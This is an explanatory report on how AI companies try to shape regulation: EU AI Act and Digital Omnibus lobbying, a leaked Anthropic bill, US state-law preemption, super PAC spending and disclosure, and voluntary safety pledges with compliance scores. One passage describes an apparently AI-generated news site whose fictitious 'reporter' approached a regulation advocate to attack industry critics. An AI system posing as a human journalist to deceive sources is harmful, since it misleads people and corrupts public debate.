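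None of this measures influence, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other kinds of regulation is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them show a court that they considered it.

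### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Commission consulted the public in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the responses, which came from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other organisations in the EU. Every type of organisation expressed some concern about AI and supported mandatory requirements of some kind. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. So the argument in Europe was more about how strict the law should be than about whether to have one. However, a company might have been more accommodating in a public consultation than in a private meeting.

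Once there was a draft, the lobbying became more specific. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. One European interviewee mentioned that 77% of senior Commission figures' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Some imbalance in access is natural because the companies will have to obey the law, but it means that officials heard much less from everyone else.

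The lobbying continued after the Act passed. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports on an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and said the companies had structural advantages from early in the process. Birhane and colleagues add that the code grew weaker over successive drafts until its human rights protections became optional.

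### The digital omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules, began in November 2025 as a Commission proposal within a wider package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Two months later, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), which compares the Commission's text with lobbying papers on three changes to the AI Act. Both can now be compared with the law the EU adopted in the summer of 2026.

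| Issue | What the industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | Dot Europe: drop the duty. DigitalEurope: abolish registration of AI systems altogether | Drop the duty | Kept the duty |
| Start of the high-risk rules | CCIA and DigitalEurope: wait at least 12 months after the standards are ready. Meta: pause the Act | A delay of almost a year and a half | A delay, with fixed new dates |
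| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow it for all AI systems and models | Allow it more widely | Kept a test of strict necessity |

Dot Europe, DigitalEurope and CCIA are trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies.

The industry got much of what it wanted from the Commission and less from the legislators. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that the May 2026 agreement between the European Parliament and national governments restored the registration duty and the strict-necessity test. The law firm Lewis Silkin thought the duty closed a potential loophole, because a company could otherwise have exempted itself with no public record.

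The delay was the industry's clearest success, but it was not quite what the industry had requested. CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted the start date to depend on the technical standards, which would have postponed the rules again whenever the standards were late. The EU instead set fixed dates, so the rules begin whether or not the standards are finished. Meta wanted the whole Act paused, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

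The legislators also made the law stricter in one respect, by adding the ban on non-consensual sexual imagery. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*, by the law firm Reed Smith, counts the ban among the "more restrictive new rules" in a deal that otherwise largely followed the draft.

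The European Parliament reports that it approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law's critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) quoted the charge that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gained time. Industry found the wider package too slow and digital-rights groups found it too drastic, according to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026).

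### When a rule matches a request

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) points out that seven of the eight changes in the campaign groups' analysis closely match industry positions. However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose work on capture Tran and colleagues draw on, argues that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Officials may have already wanted the same thing, or both sides may have been responding to the same problem. A company may also have asked for a change because it had heard that the change was coming.

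The delay had several possible causes. Besides the late standards, *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, cites unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, had its own reasons to support the delay. The EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026) describes giving companies more time and cutting red tape as the group's biggest priority. Heads of government had also been asking for simpler rules since October 2024, a year before the proposal, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Companies may still have had influence, because they had been telling politicians for years that European rules were too burdensome, and agenda-setting works best when politicians come to regard an industry's view as their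 own.

A little arithmetic shows why some matches are better evidence than others. The weight of a match depends on this ratio:

chance of a match if the request made a difference ÷ chance of a match if it did not

A phrase shared by a law and a company's paper can be stronger evidence of influence than a shared goal, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that lobbying did or did not cause a change. The standards were so late that some delay was likely anyway, so the chance of a delay might be 90% if lobbying had an influence and 60% if it did not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability of influence only from 50% to 60%. If a law contains an unusual phrase from a company's paper, the chances of that might be 50% and 2%. The ratio is 25, which raises the probability from 50% to 96%.

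The campaign groups' paper includes wording that lets readers compare Google's requests with the privacy part of the omnibus. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "a disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed that companies could refuse when a person "abuses" the right to make such requests. Both versions would weaken the right, but the Commission did not copy Google's wording. The match is closer on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Google wanted websites to be able to measure their own audiences without asking for consent, and the Commission proposed an exception that would allow this. But the Commission had already included a similar exception in a 2017 privacy proposal, so the idea may not have come from Google.

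Another weakness of the seven-in-eight figure is that the campaign groups started from changes the Commission had made and then looked for requests that resembled them. With so many companies and associations submitting papers, they were likely to find some. A fairer test would list everything the industry had requested and count how much of it the Commission granted. The groups did acknowledge one exception, concluding that insurers had mattered more than technology companies on automated decisions about people.

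Comparing successive drafts shows when a change entered the text and who took it out. The Commission's proposal alone would suggest that the industry had won on all three AI Act changes, and the final law doesn't show how close it came. The drafts also narrow the search for influence. For the registration duty, the relevant meetings are those the Commission held before November 2025.

Researchers can learn least from drafts about the period before the first one is written. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like. To study it, researchers need emails, minutes and any text that companies gave to officials.

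### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Wei and colleagues note that companies often support regulation more warmly in public than in private, so the bill is a useful check on Anthropic's public statements.

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators who examine models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

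That promise may mean that Anthropic intended to override fewer state laws than the draft implied, or that it decided to ask for less after the criticism. A revised text would help settle this, because readers could check which state laws survived in each version. The draft also gives researchers a company's full wording from before any law passed, which they lacked for the omnibus. If Congress later adopts the same court test for blocking a model, the match would help show whether the draft influenced the law, because the test is a specific choice that the main bill did not include.

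Drafting a bill for legislators is legal and common, and a company that proposes its own regulation may know which requirements are workable. The leak does not show that any member of Congress had agreed to the text.

### Trade deals

Companies can also seek a rule that binds legislators before they start to draft. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, alleged that trade deals were being used to settle regulatory questions. A trade agreement can do this by limiting what its members may require of foreign companies. For example, the agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada brought into force in 2020 stops each government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of its sale. If a legislature later wanted to inspect AI systems before their release, its country might already have promised not to require such access.

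The argument for such a clause is that it prevents governments from demanding trade secrets in exchange for market access. The 2020 agreement also lets regulators and courts obtain source code for a specific investigation. That exception protects investigations better than routine checks on every product, so how much a future AI law could do depends on the exact wording.

Trade pressure can also shape rules without a clause in a trade agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that the Trump administration backed the industry's campaign to delay the AI Act. If so, European officials had to weigh their relations with Washington as well as the companies' arguments, but the lobbying papers record only the arguments. Researchers would find it hard to separate the effects of the two, because governments usually negotiate in private and publish a trade agreement only after they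 finish.

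## Spending records: elections, lobbying and the attempt to block state laws

American law requires political groups to report much of what they raise and spend, so election money is better documented than private meetings. According to Stan (2026), *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the biggest AI spenders want preemption, meaning a single national framework that overrides state AI laws, and the defeat of lawmakers who push tougher rules. They publicly argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow development. A weak national framework could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

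### The attempt to override state laws

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but that effort produced no law either.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order puts pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows what happened next through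 the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed the administration at every step.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that relies on implied preemption, a doctrine that lets courts set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law even if Congress never explicitly said so. The draft applies this doctrine to laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives only the agency's view, and a judge would still have to agree with it.

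Lawsuits have set little legal precedent so far. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but legislators had already amended the act once.

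Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by generating realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture. Each violation carries a $500,000 penalty. xAI sued in July 2026 with the Justice Department's support, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The company argued that the ban violates freedom of speech, not that federal law overrides it. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* by AI Challenge Watch, which tracks such cases, the judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling left the free speech question open, and xAI has appealed.

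The main bill in Congress to override state AI laws comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI.

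In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand under a federal floor, whereas a federal ceiling would override it. A floor is harder to apply when laws differ in kind, for example when a state demands more audits but exempts more companies, because someone has to decide which law protects people more.

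As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026) and take over the House in January. Preemption may still come up in negotiations over a federal law. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, for instance, would have overridden some state laws.

### What a super PAC has to disclose

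A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money from people, companies and unions and spend it on advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. Super PACs grew out of court decisions in 2010, above all *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court loosened the limits on corporate election spending. The Center for Public Integrity has described how donors then used companies to hide their identities.

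Super PACs file regular reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). They must name their donors and the recipients and purposes of their payments, as Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains. Anyone can use these reports to work out how much a network spent on a race and which side it took. The reports do not show what a donor hoped to gain or what a candidate promised in private.

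If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists only the nonprofit as the donor. Many politically active nonprofits do not have to disclose their own donors, so critics call their spending "dark money".

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks account for most of the AI money in congressional races. Both support Republicans and Democrats through separate super PACs.

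| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

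The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and reported $50.3 million in its year-end filing. According to NOTUS, $50 million of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By the end of the campaign, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million. Critics often call the network OpenAI's super PAC, but the contributions linked to OpenAI came from Brockman and his wife, not the company.

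Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a few employees of Anthropic and Adobe gave its Republican arm between $1,000 and $100,000 each. Anthropic gave millions to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

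The condition has limited practical effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the nonprofit kept its promise, that money came from other donors. But a gift that pays for a nonprofit's policy work frees its other money for campaigns. Outsiders cannot check whether Public First Action kept its promise, because it does not have to name its donors.

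Other companies funded separate efforts. The news aggregator Particle News reports that Meta put $45 million into one super PAC and $65 million into new partisan ones, though the second figure may include the first. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes money going to both sides in state campaigns. State races matter to the companies because state legislators write the laws the companies want to override.

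### The Bores race

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on a single candidate.

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, ran for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents promptly. The ads against him said he could not be trusted and cited his support from other technology billionaires, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

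Estimates of total spending vary because they cover different groups and dates. The public radio station WYSU (2026) put it at more than $23 million. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. In estimates that separate the two sides, Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents, so the race is not evidence that the industry won by outspending everyone else.

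The policy result was also unclear. Leading the Future had beaten Bores, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and pledged after winning to pursue the same AI agenda. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thought neither side had gained what it wanted, because Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of regulation. Other legislators could still learn from the fact that Bores, the law's best-known author, faced $8 million in attacks, while the industry did not target Lasher in the same way.

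Few of the networks' ads elsewhere were about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, studied more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads can help an industry-friendly candidate without persuading voters that AI needs less regulation.

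### The Delaware companies

Super PACs have to report whom they pay, but the two main arms of Leading the Future reported paying almost everything to two new companies. In a complaint of 5 May 2026, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center alleged that these were shell companies set up to hide the real suppliers. Its figures cover the early part of the campaign:

| Super PAC | Company it paid | Share of reported spending | Amount |
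|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | 96.8% | over $6.4 million |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | 94.4% | over $4.1 million |

Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and have mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company appears to be a genuine supplier and that the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work. The group suspects that those firms wanted to avoid publicity, or did not want politicians to know that they were working for both parties.

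Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, reports that the group's two arms had put more than $38 million through the companies by late October. The FEC could not act on the complaint because it had too few commissioners for a quorum. The conduct is evasion if the allegation is correct, and it may still be avoision otherwise. The dispute is about who received the money, since the super PACs reported their donors.

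### The November results

After the primaries, both networks spent much less. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put their general election spending at $8.5 million shortly before the vote. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the networks had noticed how unpopular the industry had become.

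That 5% leaves out much of the spending that could have changed who went to Congress. In a safe Republican district, the winner of the Republican primary will almost certainly win in November. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission supplied nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf in a crowded Texas primary, which he won. Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on three more candidates in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

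The competitive general election on which the network spent the most money was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole campaign. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost.

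Public First called election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Republicans it backed had mostly lost close races too, and the Democratic wave had causes besides AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said before the election that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The writer Molly White's tracker, described in *Election results*, treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all the races they were already expected to win, but most of the money the super PACs spent in competitive races backed candidates who lost.

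White's most detailed figures are for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network and the model for the AI ones. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In White's slightly different count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

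The AI networks' primary records look just as good. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had won 10 of 11 races, losing only Bores's. The two networks want opposite policies, yet both won more than 90% of their decided races, so a high win rate probably doesn't show that voters or Congress are moving toward a network's position.

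### Win rates and deterrence

A super PAC's win rate can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. One super PAC supports 80 candidates in safe seats, 78 of whom would win without help, and 10 in toss-ups. Its advertising has no effect, but about 92% of its candidates can be expected to win. Another supports only 10 candidates, all in toss-ups, and its advertising raises each candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so its expected win rate is only 80%.

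| | Safe seats won | Toss-ups won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising has no effect | 78 of 80 | 5 of 10 | 92% |
| Advertising is very effective | None entered | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A super PAC can have a better win record than another while having less influence on elections, because it can choose to support likely winners. This choice also makes influence difficult to measure, since researchers would have to compare similar candidates with and without the money.

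Spending on a safe seat can still buy influence, even if it doesn't change who wins. Sledge suggested to The Intercept that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Researchers cannot test this from election results. They could look at committee votes and amendments, but a legislator who already opposed regulation would have voted the same way without the money.

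Nor do losses rule out deterrence. Suppose an attack by a super PAC reduces a legislator's chance of re-election from 95% to 75%. The super PAC will then lose three out of four of the races it enters. A legislator who is thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill believes that doing so would bring a 10% chance of such an attack. The expected cost to her is:

10% × 20 percentage points = 2 percentage points

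If a legislator expects the bill to improve her chances by only one point, she is better off leaving it alone. If enough of her colleagues reason the same way, the super PAC never has to attack anyone and has no spending to report.

The threat should be strongest in primaries. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) notes that only the parties' main super PACs can match such sums, and they rarely spend much before the general election. The threat is weaker for legislators who expect Public First to help them against an attack. Bores had more money spent for him than against him.

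The crypto industry is the usual precedent for this kind of election spending. Its super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, and the next year Congress passed the industry-backed GENIUS Act, which regulates a type of cryptocurrency called stablecoins. The timing is consistent with the spending having deterred legislators from opposing the industry, but the act also had the support of a president who favoured crypto. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks much of crypto's leverage came from legislators' fear of its dominance, and that its defeats have weakened that leverage.

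Sledge observed candidates in the 2026 general election competing to look more in favour of AI regulation, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that industry spending had made AI more visible to voters. These findings suggest that the spending did not strongly deter candidates from supporting regulation, but they do not cover legislators who quietly decided not to introduce a bill. A better test would be whether legislators who face difficult primaries began to sponsor fewer AI bills after August 2025, compared with those who do not.

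### Lobbying disclosures

Lobbying continues between elections and falls under a different law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports with Congress that give their total spending, their lobbyists' names, the subjects they raised and the institutions they contacted. Meta reported spending more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a few million.

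Lobbying totals are much harder to interpret than election spending. A super PAC has to report which candidate it supported or opposed, but a company does not have to report which side of a bill it took. A company that lists the FRONTIER Act may have wanted state laws overridden or kept. Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and antitrust, so not all of it was spent on AI rules.

Federal reports also omit most lobbying of state governments, which have their own disclosure rules, and usually omit advertising aimed at the public. Advisers do not have to register as lobbyists for a client if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time working for it. A company's federal total is therefore closer to a minimum than a full account of what it spends to influence policy.

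### Public opinion

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup did not ask whether the rules should come from Washington or the states, so the poll is weak evidence about preemption, but it is better evidence against the idea that legislators who relax AI rules are doing what their voters want.

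Opposition to data centres is easier to see. In November, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people may vote against a data centre because of electricity prices or noise and have no opinion about how a company should test its models.

Support from an AI super PAC may lose a candidate votes. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, paid for the poll. In practice, voters rarely know who is behind an ad, especially when the sponsor has a name like Think Big and the ad is about Donald Trump. The poll still suggests why a super PAC would prefer not to mention AI.

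### Campaigns that hide their sponsors

In April 2026, a purported reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, asking for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen sent the finished headline in advance and would accept only written answers. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no such reporter and concluded that his publication, *The Wire by Acutus*, was an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the AI industry.

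Model Republic also reported links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future, and inferred that the super PAC appeared to be funding the site. The inference is plausible, but consulting firms have many clients, so the links do not prove that the super PAC paid for the site. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, is a critic of OpenAI.

A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit.

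FEC reports give little detail on how Build American AI spends its money. Leading the Future reported giving the nonprofit $5 million, but the nonprofit does not have to itemise its spending on general advocacy. Its annual tax return need only name its five highest-paid contractors, and the public may not see that return until long after the election.

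## Track records: voluntary commitments in place of law

Election spending has not yet produced the single national framework that AI companies want, and it has made the industry a campaign issue. Voluntary commitments cost less and attract less hostility. Companies promise to do part of what a law might require, and politicians can announce a result without passing one.

### How a pledge can displace a law or prepare one

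A pledge reduces the pressure for a law because it meets the public's demand for action. It also lets companies influence the terms, since they can leave out whatever they would find hardest to do. A company that breaks its pledge usually faces few consequences. Regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague one.

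A pledge can also lead to a law, because companies that try out a practice show legislators that it is feasible. Safety frameworks followed this path. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write their own. California's 2025 law then required large developers to publish theirs, and a developer that violates its own framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, so they can reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less.

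The companies that made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on those issues. The pledges may have made legislators less inclined to act, but Congress has also struggled to agree on what a law should contain.

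### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short safety agreement at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The agreement is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

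The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
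3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord's text is noncommittal about later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord creates no new legal duty and sets no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". They also point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. A company can therefore keep part of the accord without changing anything.

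Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who had been sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. Administration officials reportedly helped shape the text too. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

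People who welcomed the accord disagreed about whether it was enough. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei, who called it only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it mostly a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

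So far the accord looks more like a substitute for law than preparation for it. On the day of the signing, Trump said his government would not support "guardrails". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. But Trump opposed such legislation before the accord, so the accord may only have given him a better justification for his position.

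In December the administration's AI task force agreed dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
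| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates will make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start a month before the companies have written the standards. For the final step, companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

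Companies have continued to sign other pledges. In August they agreed to a federal testing framework that, according to Fortune (2026), the government does not plan to publish. In December several of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

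### Scores on the 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments are the best available test, because companies had time to carry them out and researchers checked the results. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple the following year. The eight promises cover testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, publishing safety information, researching risks to society and using AI for social benefit.

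Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each yes supported by its own public documents. News reports and leaks did not count. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

| Company | Overall score | Score on protecting model weights |
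|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (highest) | Above 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | At least 60% | Above 0% |
| Meta | At least 60% | 0% |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Between Apple and the six above | 0% |
| Apple | 13% (lowest) | 0% |

The average score was 53%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work. Early signatories generally scored higher than late ones, but they were also mostly the companies with the largest AI research programmes, so this does not mean that signing early made them more careful.

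The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across the three questions. This is one of the more important promises because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies had promised to publish only some of the information the researchers looked for, and a company might have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some promises also suited certain companies poorly. A firm that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that the text did not apply to it.

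High scores also need caution, because companies might have done the same things without a pledge. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for dangerous abilities even if it had promised the White House nothing. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

More specific promises are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The following year, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that computing power.

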